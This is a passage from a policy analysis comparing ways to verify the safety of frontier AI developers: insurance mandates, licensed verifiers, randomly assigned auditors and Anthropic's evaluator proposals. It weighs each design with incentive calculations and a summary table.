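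Insurers could also save money by lobbying for weaker liability laws. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby in the opposite direction, and that courts in many places award larger damages against defendants who have insurance. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that insurers had much influence. That is reassuring about ordinary insurers, but an insurer owned by the leading AI companies could also draw on its owners' political influence.

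Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect information. They praise California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but limits penalties for even the largest incidents to $1 million. They admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Their main lesson from cyber insurance is that compulsory reporting of cyber incidents could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not expected insurers to gather the data.

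A government could require both reporting and insurance. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. But the reports would be confidential, and the Under Secretary's yearly summary for Congress and the President would contain only anonymised, combined figures. Insurers would need more detail to set each developer's premium.

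### Trout's two mandates

Trout argues that the effect of compulsory insurance would depend almost entirely on the details of the requirement, and compares a poorly designed one with a better one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and companies that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
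| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Not allowed for dangers such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Which insurers qualify | Any, including captives | Only highly rated ones, and no pure captives |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the shallow mandate, making some effort to price the risk but mostly waiting to see what claims came in. The largest companies, such as Microsoft and Google DeepMind, would insure themselves through captives. Other insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The verifier in the example would then lose nothing in a disaster, and could profitably insure a developer that was certain to cause one. As a useful side effect, the mandate would speed up insurers' move from ordinary policies to separate ones for AI.

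The deep mandate would give an insurer a much stronger reason to investigate, but developers might struggle to find one, because Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. If the law required $2 billion of cover that nobody would sell, frontier developers would have to stop work, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory".

Trout would therefore have policymakers offer the leading AI developers a choice. They could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If they failed to agree, the government would create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers share a risk the ordinary market won't cover, and force insurers to take part. Trout expects the pool to charge much higher premiums and probably do less to reduce losses, so developers would have reason to choose the mutual.

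Trout estimates that cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, so each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending test would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the premium would add between 4 and 6 per cent to that spending. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford it. But a new mutual with five members, each paying $160 million a year, would need two and a half years to collect $2 billion, even if none made a claim. Until then it would have to rely on reinsurers or on a right to demand more money from its members, like the one NEIL has.

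Suppose the verifier becomes the only insurer in this market and charges $160 million for $2 billion of cover. The developer can no longer threaten to take its business elsewhere, so the calculation no longer includes future profit. The threshold is 160 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 16 per cent. Halving a 1 per cent yearly risk would now save the insurer $5 million a year, twenty times as much as the licensed IVO would save.

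The threshold remains high because the premium is high. As with compulsory terrorism insurance, a reader would also need to see the price, because they could learn nothing from the mere fact that a developer had cover. No rival insurer would offer a price for comparison, but a reader could compare what the insurer charged each of the five developers. Trout's evidence that this design would work comes largely from American nuclear insurance, whose inspectors deal with machines that change much more slowly than AI models do.

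### Outside testing without capital at risk

Another approach is to remove the verifier's reasons to be lenient rather than add to its possible losses. Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed version in their work on frontier AI auditing. Ball, Weil and Trout are among the co-authors, as are employees of Fathom and AIUC, although according to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

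Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors need more private information and assess the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

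Under all the insurance proposals, an insurer can still approve a dangerous developer if the developer deceives it, even with $2 billion at risk. More capital would give the insurer a stronger reason to demand access, but not a way to detect hidden evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own tests, and want each conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal, could withdraw the accreditation of careless firms. It would need the kind of expertise that Weil doubts a government can assemble, though a nonprofit might find it easier to hire specialists.

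They give insurance a supporting role. Governments should quickly decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and should require explicit cover for those risks when buying from frontier developers. The purchasing requirement could begin without a law that applied to everyone, because it would use the government's power as a customer.

Suppose an agency assigns the verifier to the developer at random and pays it from a fund that all developers pay into. The verifier no longer gains $20 million by being lenient, so its threshold falls to zero, but it may still be tempted to skimp. If a careless assessment costs $2 million less than a careful one, and losing its accreditation would cost the verifier $100 million, the agency has to catch only one careless assessment in fifty to make care worthwhile, compared with one lenient verdict in five when the developer chose the verifier.

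This design has the strongest direct evidence because the Gujarat experiment tested a similar combination. For claims about rare disasters, however, an agency could re-check only whether the evaluator ran its tests properly, not whether its conclusion was right.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic (2026) adopted parts of this approach in a policy framework published in June. The framework would require leading developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main claims. To prevent "evaluator shopping", government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

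Random assignment and pooled payment are only suggestions, so a legislature could adopt the basic requirement and let developers pick their own evaluators. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how strict they are, but a company that wanted a lenient evaluator would have little reason to suggest random assignment.

Anthropic argues that complying with a federal law should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour, or even a presumption in its favour under state law. This is the opposite of the liability shield in SB 813. Anthropic's proposed obligations for developers do not include compulsory insurance. They would ban intentionally false statements about required evaluations, but an evaluator that made an honest mistake would have no capital at risk.

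In October, Anthropic presented lawmakers with a draft bill based on the framework. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that the bill would have independent evaluators routinely review models and would let the government block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. By then, the Trump administration had rejected calls for more oversight.

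Anthropic's chief executive has asked for outside testing too. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators work inside the laboratories and that the government be able to block risky training. In June, Amodei had suggested modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, whose inspectors have no financial stake in the planes they certify.

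### The designs side by side

The table applies each design to the same verifier. The second-to-last column shows how much the verifier would save per year, on average, by halving a 1 per cent risk of disaster.

| Design | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays it | Endorsement threshold | Saved by halving the risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed IVO | Developer | Developer | 40% | $250,000 | Analogies with bank supervision and product testing; the record of rating agencies counts against it |
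| Weil's insurer, $500 million of cover | Developer | Developer, through premiums | 24% | $1.25 million | Insurers' product laboratories and crash tests; the record of cyber insurance counts against it |
| Shallow mandate, disasters excluded | Developer | Developer, through premiums | None: any risk pays | $0 | Trout's forecast, from insurers' behaviour in other new markets |
| Deep mandate, $2 billion of cover | The law, by leaving one insurer | Developer, through premiums | 16% | $5 million | Nuclear insurers |
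| Assigned auditor | Agency, at random | Common fund | 0% | $250,000 | The Gujarat experiment |

A law could use both the assigned auditor, who has the least reason to flatter the developer, and the insurer under the deep mandate, who has the most reason to prevent a disaster. An agency would assign the auditor and publish its findings, and the insurer would read them before setting its price. If the insurer charged far more than the findings seemed to justify, readers would know that a company with $2 billion at risk disagreed with the auditor.
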